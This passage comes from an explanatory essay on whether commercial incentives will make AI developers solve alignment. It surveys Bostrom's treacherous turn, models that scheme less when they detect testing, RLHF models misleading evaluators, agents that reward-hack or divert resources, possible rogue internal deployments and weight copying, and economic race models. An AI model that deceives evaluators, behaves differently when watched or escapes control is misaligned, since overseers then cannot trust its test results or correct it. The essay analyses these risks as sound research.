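The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of general models as "anemic" and expects tort law, under which victims sue for damages, to largely govern the most advanced AI until that changes. The Hugging Face case ought to suit tort law, because the victim and the company responsible are both known. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents could help OpenAI's defence by drawing investigators' attention away from managers' decisions and the conditions in which the agents ran. Liability can change a company's behaviour only if courts are willing to trace the harm not just to an AI system but also to something the company should have done differently.

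### Adoption as the test

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could spread through consequential tasks faster than regulators can respond. They raised this objection themselves in 2025, when they said they had seen no rapid adoption in such tasks and called the adoption rate a key measure to watch.

Early figures suggested slow adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Surveys found that most doctors used AI, but these uses included routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. According to the 2025 guide, only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from leaving the decision to AI.

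In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan said that software engineers had adopted coding agents particularly rapidly. He did not think this contradicted his theory, because people still decide what to build and answer for the result. He also reported that over about 24 months of model releases from three leading companies, accuracy on two benchmarks had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. The difference matters to buyers because an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, which a company could then give it, or it might fail unpredictably on any task.

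Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person in charge. But companies do not always wait to find out what works. He mentioned that many had rushed to automate business processes and were now discovering the limits, the costs and even legal liabilities, as when an agent deletes a company's live data. This is a kind of market discipline, but it came after the damage, whereas in the paperclip example the agent has to prove itself first. Narayanan is also testing his own theory, and the figures on doctors stop at 2024, so it is too early to treat the question of adoption as settled.

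Nobody could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack from adoption figures either, because it didn't depend on any hospital or bank adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. A year after describing control as not particularly hard, they call it important but not "a solved problem", though they still expect it to keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm.

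These concessions weaken the optimistic half of their position and strengthen the other half. They believe that known control methods would have prevented the attack, which means a leading AI company had a remedy and did not use it. Their history of steamboats and mines suggests that this is likely when a company does not bear the full cost of an accident. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats alignment as only one of many defences and describes resilience as the most neglected.

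They also concede in the 2025 guide that their whole theory is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces better AI systems. Even then, they expect slow-moving institutions outside the laboratory to limit the effects. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the leading agents' papers.

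## The view that capabilities can outrun alignment

Garfinkel, Shah, and Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for different reasons, but their arguments all rely on people noticing faults in time to fix them. Many people who work on AI safety doubt that this will continue as systems become more capable. Some think that buyers cannot see the most serious faults, or that a capable system will hide them. Others point out that a model can do harm before anyone buys it, or that repairs which work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. Someone can reject one of these objections and still accept another. Each implies only that a dangerous system could be built before alignment is solved, not that alignment is impossible.

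### Buyers pay for what they can see

Commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, Akash agreed that safety matters to AI companies' profits but doubted that profit would lead them to solve the hardest parts of alignment. Because customers can reward only what they notice, Akash expected companies to make sure that a system appears to do what users want, which doesn't guarantee that it really does or that it will continue to as it becomes more powerful.

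This view denies Garfinkel's premise that a system must be aligned before it is useful enough to sell. Suppose customers complain that an accounting agent conceals discrepancies. Its maker could train the agent to report every discrepancy it finds, or train it on reviewers' ratings until the complaints stop. Sales would recover in either case, but after the second method the maker might not know whether the agent had become honest or had only learned to hide discrepancies where reviewers don't look.

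Akash thought commercial pressure would prevent most embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour had recently made the front page of the New York Times. That pressure would do much less for research on deceptive alignment, which has no obvious customers. Akash also worried that companies would fool themselves. If they solved only the problems that kept them from selling their systems, the systems would look safe, and nobody would have done the research that could show otherwise.

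An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how human approval can diverge from quality (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). To check whether an imperfect reward had taught models to persuade people of wrong answers, the researchers also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. On the 160 tasks that people then evaluated, accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model explained its correct answers poorly, so evaluators tended to mark those answers "unsure". A company that chose between the two question-answering models by customer approval could easily pick the less accurate one.

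The programming results were more encouraging. With the accurate reward, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked. Many software buyers can also test a program by running it. The appearance argument is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check, such as advice whose effects take years to appear, and weakest where bad work soon causes a failure.

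Another reader replied that Aschenbrenner had never relied on customers alone, and that government-required tests might be much harder to fool than an ordinary buyer. That is a fair reply as long as the system behaves the same way in the tests as it does elsewhere.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which that condition fails and careful people's reasoning leads to disaster. AI systems gradually take over driving cars and trucks, running household robots and controlling military drones. Now and then a truck crashes or a drone kills civilians, and investigators blame the system's poor judgment. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer.

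A research group then develops a system with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as the researchers make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has a weak case, because earlier alarms proved false, the trend is clear, large industries depend on the technology, and the test results are excellent. The researchers then release the system, and it turns against them.

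An AI system might have a goal that its developers would reject if they knew about it. While the system is weak, revealing the goal would lead them to change it or shut it down, so the system does better by cooperating. A more intelligent version understands this more clearly and cooperates more reliably. Once the system is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate, and Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". The system's goal stays the same throughout, but greater intelligence, which had improved its behaviour, now makes it worse.

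The argument challenges the kind of trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which an organisation gives a system important work after it has done well in smaller jobs. It also contradicts Shah's expectation that a series of milder failures would come before a catastrophe. Bostrom even imagines a system that accepts being shut down. It malfunctions in some interesting way, the engineers think they have learned something about AI, and they trust its successor more, although the successor has similar goals.

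In another version, the system does not plan to deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best method it knows is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes capable enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, tests cannot find a hidden plan because none exists, and the badly chosen goal produces good behaviour because the system's ability is limited.

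Optimists reply that deception is a skill, and that systems will get caught while they are still bad at it. This protects people only if clumsy deception comes well before skilled deception, researchers recognise the early attempts as deception rather than ordinary mistakes, and their response removes the tendency to deceive, not just the clumsiness.

Bostrom's story also requires that by the time a system has aims its developers would object to, it already understands that they are watching and can control what they see. Alternatively, developers may catch and retrain clumsy deceivers, leaving only the skilled ones. The electrode version requires only that the system find a new way to reach its goal after it has become too strong to correct.

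There is now some evidence on this, but it does not clearly favour either side. 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, interviewed Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research in December 2025 about scheming, which he defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Wiblin said in his introduction that models were increasingly aware of being tested and tended to scheme less when they thought they were. Optimists can point out that researchers caught the scheming, so at least some deception has appeared while it is still crude. But if models scheme less whenever they notice a test, their test results make them look safer than they are, and the error grows as they get better at noticing.

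Some critics of Bostrom say that today's language models have already refuted his account. These models are fairly general, mostly do what people ask, and show no sign of waiting for a chance to seize power. This is a reasonable reading of how current models behave, and the simplest one. It is weaker as a forecast, because Bostrom also expects good behaviour from systems too weak to gain by misbehaving.

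### What a clean record proves

Even without deception, a record with no failures proves less than it seems to. Surgeons faced this problem in the 1990s, when some reported no deaths in a series of keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restated a simple rule that if something has not happened in n cases, its highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

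Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the chance of failure on each task is p, the chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the maker of an accounts agent tests it on 300,000 tasks and finds no failures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate is then about 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. If customers give the agent 100 million tasks a day, the test result is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the maker would need 300 million tasks without a failure, which is three days of use by all its customers, and only customers could supply that many.

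The harm from 1,000 failures a day depends on what they are. Accountants can cope with invoices in the wrong category, but if one failure in a thousand empties a company's bank account, this happens to one company a day.

The rule also requires independent trials, each with the same chance of failure, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. AI systems can easily break this condition. The tasks in the test would have to resemble a random sample of the tasks that customers later bring. If the maker tested only companies with one currency and one bank, the 300,000 successes would not show how the agent would perform for a company with branches in twelve countries. Nor would they show what the agent does when it has an opportunity that was absent from the test, such as a payment system with no human approval.

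For a system that might be deceptive, the value of a clean record depends on what a deceptive system would have done in the same tests. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that an agent is dishonest, and assumes that an honest agent would pass every task. If a dishonest agent would give itself away about once in 100,000 tasks, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 unnoticed. After a clean test, the auditor's suspicion should fall to

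(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.006

or a little over half of one per cent. If a dishonest agent would never give itself away during a test, the 0.05 becomes 1 and the suspicion stays at 10 per cent, however many tasks the auditor adds. The figures are invented, but they show why Shah and Bostrom can look at the same record and draw opposite conclusions. They disagree about how often a deceptive system would slip.

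More tests of the same kind cannot settle that disagreement. 80,000 Hours asked Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, what would convince her that a model had no deep motivation to escape human control.

In *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra said that she did not yet know what tests or arguments would show whether a model is deceiving us, and that this was in some sense the heart of the alignment problem. Evidence from inside the model, such as what it is computing when it answers, might help where its behaviour cannot.

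### Harm before anyone buys

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both expect an unaligned system to meet resistance when a company tries to sell or deploy it. This protects people only if the system does little harm before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that it might do a great deal of harm. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices. It says those products mainly endanger their users, so testing them just before sale makes sense, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

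METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. Or the model could pursue unintended goals while the company is training it or using it internally, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Even if a company withdraws a product or stops using a model internally, somebody could still steal the weights. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast them before training. Society already expects researchers who handle dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before they have a product to sell.

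An AI company's most valuable use of its models may also be internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers, which could be worth far more than its income from customers. It would also have a reason to keep the model to itself, since competitors can use whatever it sells. The company would then depend less on customers just as its systems became more dangerous.

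Companies already use models internally before selling them. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Some of the delay was due to caution, as OpenAI used the early version of Voice Engine for safety research. The amount of work models do internally has grown quickly since then. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Research also involves deciding what to study, so this figure does not mean that Claude does 80 per cent of Anthropic's research.

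A supporter of Garfinkel could answer that the company is just another customer. An AI that fakes its research results is as useless to Anthropic as a robot that rips cushions is to a householder, and Anthropic's engineers are more likely than most buyers to notice. This is a good answer for visible faults, but it does not cover a model that does excellent research while having aims that differ from its developer's. Nor does it cover theft and misuse, which can happen even when a model works as its developer intended.

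Stix and colleagues also think that companies have weaker reasons to make a model safe for their own staff than for the public, because internal safety affects their reputation less. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which creates pressure to loosen them for internal work. Stix and colleagues admitted in 2025 that they were partly speculating, since outsiders knew so little. More recent reports support their concern. In October 2026, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026) that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading developers could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" that ran without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that could withstand serious efforts to stop them.

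When companies release AI systems, customers and journalists find problems, and the companies often fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that this doesn't happen with systems used internally, because outsiders don't know what is happening. American drug companies, by contrast, must give the regulator detailed trial plans before they begin testing and results while it continues.

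*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. A company's decision not to sell a model it thinks is too unsafe, which an optimist might see as the market working, does not prevent the model from being stolen or used internally.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes closing the gap by requiring more releases. He argues that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, which he thinks would help companies improve alignment step by step. This would bring customers back into the process at the point where Stix and colleagues expect them to drop out. The proposal would work best for faults that ordinary users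 can find. Releasing a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands would expose the public to harm that the company had contained by keeping the model internal.

### Repairs that stop working

Even if developers see the faults in time and try hard to fix them, they may learn only how to fix the faults of weak systems. Shah expected researchers to find causes instead of patching symptoms. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a long series of successful patches could end badly.

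Christiano expects machine learning to help people get what they can measure much faster than it helps them get what they want, because it is very good at trial and error. For example, if you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick result to measure.

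In one of his examples, a city might reward an AI system for reducing reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. One commenter on the essay, Donald Hobson, imagined such a system making the crime report form longer so that fewer people filled it in. He found this reassuring, because officials would soon notice, and the system would have to be patched many times before it found a trick that they missed. But the same process could also be worrying, because each patch removes only a trick that officials can see, and the system keeps searching for others if the reward stays the same.

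Christiano thinks that for a while people will be able to fix problems as they notice them, by improving the measure and forbidding the worst abuses. Eventually, though, the systems will become too complicated for people to check without the help of other AI systems, which will also have learned by trial and error to satisfy some measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People will be getting richer, experts will disagree about whether the results are good, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals.

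The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence for its own sake will perform well, because good performance is how it gains influence. Christiano is unsure how often training will produce such systems. They are more likely because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers modify successful systems gradually, so a system may acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seeking systems appear, giving more responsibility to the ones that seem honest will reward them for seeming honest, whether or not they are.

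Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may not see any medium-sized ones to warn them of larger ones. Companies that respond promptly to customers would then remove the evidence that might have persuaded them, or a government, to do something more expensive. The first large failure could come during a war or a major cyberattack, when many automated systems go wrong together and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

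Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the comments, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, which fits the fairly low risk he gave AI Impacts. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay half-aligned for long, as the essay describes. He argued that if people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo much of the earlier damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control. In his view, a great deal depends on how good the patches are when AI systems first become able to do alignment research.

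## Do competing firms invest enough in safety? Economic models

Suppose an AI developer worth $5 billion discovers that its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost society $100 billion. A fix would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The fix is worth $500 million a year to society (0.005 × $100 billion), ten times its price. But the developer cannot lose more than its own value, so the fix is worth at most $25 million a year to its owners (0.005 × $5 billion), half its price. A developer that looks only at profit will decline it.

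Heavier legal liability would not change the decision, since a disaster would already ruin the company. Even removing the danger completely would be worth only $50 million to the owners. Suppose the same model also misreads one invoice in fifty, and customers who bring in $60 million of profit a year are about to leave because of it. Spending $50 million to correct that fault would be profitable, although the public would gain far less from it than from removing the danger.

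The example includes only financial gains and losses. Managers might still pay for the fix out of concern for their own safety, as Shah expects, but they would do so despite the commercial incentive.

An AI disaster would be an extreme externality, and economists call the resulting underinvestment in safety a market failure. Bengio and colleagues give a smaller example, an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent. They expect companies to have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. Harm from AI is hard to trace because the model's developer, the application's builder, the company that deploys it and the user may all share responsibility.

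The calculation also leaves out bargaining with customers and competition from rivals. Economists have begun to add these to their models, and whether firms invest enough in safety in those models depends a lot on which they add.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Most companies that use AI buy access to another company's model and adapt it to their own work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, then suffers the fine or the damage to its reputation.

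The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, and after that decides how much safety training to add. Finally, the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. Everyone tries to maximise profit and foresees what the others will do later.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If b is $10 and β is 0.5, then 100 training examples leave an accident cost of $1 per sale, 400 leave 50 cents, and 1,600 leave 25 cents. Each halving takes four times as much data. At some point another example costs more than it saves, and the agency stops. The agency's own data count in full towards n, while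 the provider's data count for less because they are less specific to the agency's work.

Competition makes the agencies train on more safety data than they would if they acted together. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, taking some of those sales from its rivals. The captured sales are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. If there are five agencies with fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. With β at 0.5, the agencies train on about three-quarters more safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

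Joint profit is a low standard because it ignores the customers. Tsoy also compares the agencies' choice with the one that maximizes "market welfare", which adds customers' gains from buying the service to joint profit. By that measure, the same five agencies invest slightly too little. They would invest too much only if their services were more alike or there were more agencies. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

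More competitors can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, the level of safety an agency would choose for itself falls as the number of agencies rises, because each agency has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of a safety improvement.

The provider, by contrast, suffers no accidents in the basic model and invests only because agencies will pay more for a safer product. But it has to bargain for that payment after it has done the training, and each agency bargains only for itself, so the provider receives only part of what its work is worth. Suppose it gets half of the gain through a flat subscription, and it needs four times as much data to double the benefit to the agencies. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would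 gain by jointly paying for more, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately.

Tsoy argues informally that adding more providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. If so, competition between developers would not close the gap. Companies that build on a provider's model would also struggle to close it. A travel agency can train a chatbot on questions about cancelled bookings, but only the provider is well placed to find out whether the underlying model behaves differently when nobody is checking.

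### What rules and liability change

A government could set a minimum level of safety for the agencies' finished chatbots. Tsoy finds that this changes nothing if the agencies already exceed the minimum. If the minimum is above their current level, they have to do more for safety, and the provider does at least as much as before.

A minimum safety level for the provider's model works less directly. While the agencies are still training their own chatbots, they respond to a safer model by doing less safety work themselves, so the total amount stays the same until the provider's work alone exceeds what they wanted. A moderate rule can still be worthwhile, since one provider can do work that every agency would otherwise repeat. A very strict rule of either kind might lead agencies to reject AI or the provider to leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety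 rules could reduce investment in safety. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The results on regulation also assume perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption when faults are hard to detect.

In Tsoy's model, if the law transfers part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety investment does not change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Investment depends on the total liability across the whole chain. Increasing that total raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, which can reduce investment.

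These results apply to small, frequent errors that become steadily rarer with more data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never make the product less useful, which largely removes the conflict between safety and performance that worries many developers. The model explains well why a company would correct misread invoices, and why its supplier might do too little to help. But in the example of the $100 billion disaster, the costs that companies in the model try to reduce would include almost none of the loss.

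### Agents that divert resources

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices would restrain AI agents that use their owners' resources for something the owners do not want. Tsoy's model instead covers chatbots that make mistakes.

In Pinter's model, a company gives an agent a stock of computing capacity, A. The agent spends an amount b on an unauthorised task, such as reward hacking, and the rest on useful work. It chooses b to maximise

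m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π(A − b) is the company's profit from the useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score from the unauthorised task. X is the total amount that agents divert across the economy, and m(X) is the share of profits that companies can expect to keep. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income. For example, an agent might attack systems outside its own company, or a failure might spread through systems that many companies share. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all income, m is 0.9.

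The agent is partly aligned, since it cares about the company's profit, but it also cares about a score that the owner does not value. The owner knows this and cannot directly control what the agent does with the capacity. Pinter gives the score the form f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b0), so each extra unit of diversion adds less to it than the one before. The agent stops diverting at the point where

m(X) × marginal profit = ψ/(b0 + b)

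Marginal profit is what the company would earn from one more unit of useful AI work. The value of ψ sets how strongly the score attracts the agent, and b0 affects how quickly that attraction fades.

With ψ = 3 and b0 = 1, an agent facing m = 1 and a marginal profit of 2 diverts 0.5 units, because 3/(1 + 0.5) = 2. If m falls to 0.9, diversion rises to 0.67. If m stays at 1 but marginal profit rises to 2.5, diversion falls to 0.2. These figures hold prices fixed within each case. In the full model, diversion by many agents moves m and marginal profit in opposite directions.

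Marginal profit changes because wages change. When agents across the economy divert capacity, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back to it. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

The change in m counteracts this. More diversion makes a shared loss more likely, and that loss would reduce profits but not the agent's score, so the score becomes more attractive by comparison as profits become less certain. For instance, a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software.

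When the second effect is strong enough, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents divert either about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. Each outcome is self-fulfilling because agents act on how much diversion they expect. If they expect little, profits look fairly safe and useful work is worth doing. If they expect a great deal, profits look likely to disappear, so they chase the score. A third balance, at about 35 per cent, is unstable, meaning that a small error in expectations grows.

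The better state can still be dangerous. Even when agents divert only 3 per cent of capacity, Pinter's formula gives a probability of about 14 per cent for the common loss, which in this example destroys 99 per cent of output. Prices keep most of the agents' capacity at work, but they don't directly affect how much damage the diverted capacity can do.

Price discipline also depends on the agent caring about profit, because an agent that didn't would not respond to wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might value its company's revenue because the revenue pays for its computing. Garfinkel's argument relies instead on buyers refusing to use a misaligned system. Pinter's basic model cannot test whether they would, since its companies can't produce anything without AI. It does show that a company might knowingly keep using a misaligned agent because the useful part of the agent's work can still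 be worth more than the agent costs.

### Too much capacity, too little checking

Pinter then lets companies decide how much AI capacity to install. In an economy with a single industry, they generally install too much if agents divert some of it and the feedback from common risk is not too strong. Each company treats wages and the chance of a common loss as fixed. But when every company expands, wages rise, which weakens price discipline, and agents divert more capacity, which makes a common loss more likely. In one example, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

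This conclusion can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and agents in the software industry divert much of their capacity from useful work. More AI in the device industry increases the supply of devices and makes software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a small tax on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, so a government would need to know a lot about both before using such a tax.

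Companies in the model can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that does not work. Pinter finds that companies do not necessarily spend too little on verification, unlike in the example of the $50 million fix. If every company verifies more, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the benefit. Whether extra verification is worthwhile then depends on how much it reduces the common risk.

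The gain is clearer if companies shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output hardly changes at first, while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall. No company has enough reason to make this shift alone, because most of the reduction in risk benefits others. This is probably Pinter's most useful result for alignment, because it suggests that companies can spend heavily on AI and still divide the money badly between making agents more powerful and checking what they do.

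The size these effects might reach is very uncertain. Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity agents divert, so Pinter took the parameter values from AI models. Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok produced twelve assessments of a hypothetical group of 10,000 software companies over one year. They estimated the agents' preferences, the chance of a common loss if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and the share of income that would survive.

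The AI systems' central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. But low diversion was largely an input, because most of the systems had estimated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Two of the 36 further scenarios the systems proposed gave a chance of loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. These are guesses by AI systems about AI systems. They help show what the equations would imply under different assumptions, but they are not evidence that real agents divert little.

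### When companies race to be first

Neither model includes a special reward for the first company to build powerful AI. Such a reward is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI system wins everything.

Each team in their model has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

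How much a team will risk depends partly on what it thinks of its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues measure this by enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not mind who builds the system as long as it is safe. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses

s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its choice while the others kept theirs.

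With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but five teams still run a 60 per cent risk. The risk also grows as μ falls, because a lower μ means that cutting corners gives a larger advantage.

Information about capabilities can also increase the risk. For two teams at e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and it rises by the same amount if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning without taking risks. When capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if a rival is close. AI companies publish test scores with their new models, so their situation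 is probably closer to the public case than to the one in which no team knows even its own capability.

Adding teams to the race can raise or lower the risk. It can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams have less need to cut corners.

### Shah's case for caution

Shah argued in 2020 that the equilibrium is for every developer to be cautious. Going a little faster would give a developer slightly more influence over the future but also slightly raise the chance that everyone dies. He thought this was a bad trade, whatever the other developers did.

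The formula of Armstrong and colleagues allows for this. Complete safety is an equilibrium whenever enmity times the number of teams (e × n) is no larger than μ. With three teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.3 is low enough. At that level, each team values a rival's safe success at 70 per cent of its own. Shah is in effect saying that developers' enmity is low, or that they gain little by skimping on safety.

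But the teams in the race model understand the danger perfectly, and they still take large risks when enmity is high. So for developers to be cautious, they must think that losing the race would be tolerable, as well as agree that AI could kill them. Shah partly recognises this. He would worry more if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage, or if the risk were real but some developers did not believe in it. He also regarded this argument as quite weak if AI suddenly jumped far ahead. In his United Nations speech about winning "super intelligence", Trump expressed the sort of belief that would make caution harder.

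A later model by Fudenberg and Koh gives Shah some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a model of two companies that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The companies can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that ignorance makes a race safer. The results may differ because companies that restrain themselves over a long period need some way to see that their rivals are doing the same.

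### How much the prize matters

Gan's own model separates two reasons for a company to go too fast. The company bears only part of the extra risk it creates, as in the example of the $50 million fix, and it gains if it arrives before its rivals. Liability for accidents could weaken the first reason without affecting the second.

The model has three leading companies and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common limit on research chosen to serve their joint interests. The limit reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent, mainly because safety researchers have more time to learn how to control each new level of capability.

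Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over time. At racing speed, another month of delay reduces it by 0.083. A company that weighed only earlier profits against its own share of the danger would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075. The companies in the model refuse because they might lose the prize for arriving first.

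Removing that prize would close more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. The figure is lower if the calculation starts with companies bearing the full risk, because they would already be slower when the prize was removed. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

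Sharing every discovery immediately would remove both problems. No company could get ahead, and each would face all of the danger its research created, so in the model they would slow to the same pace as under a common limit. Real companies that release their AI models openly do so after a delay and keep some of their research private. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published.

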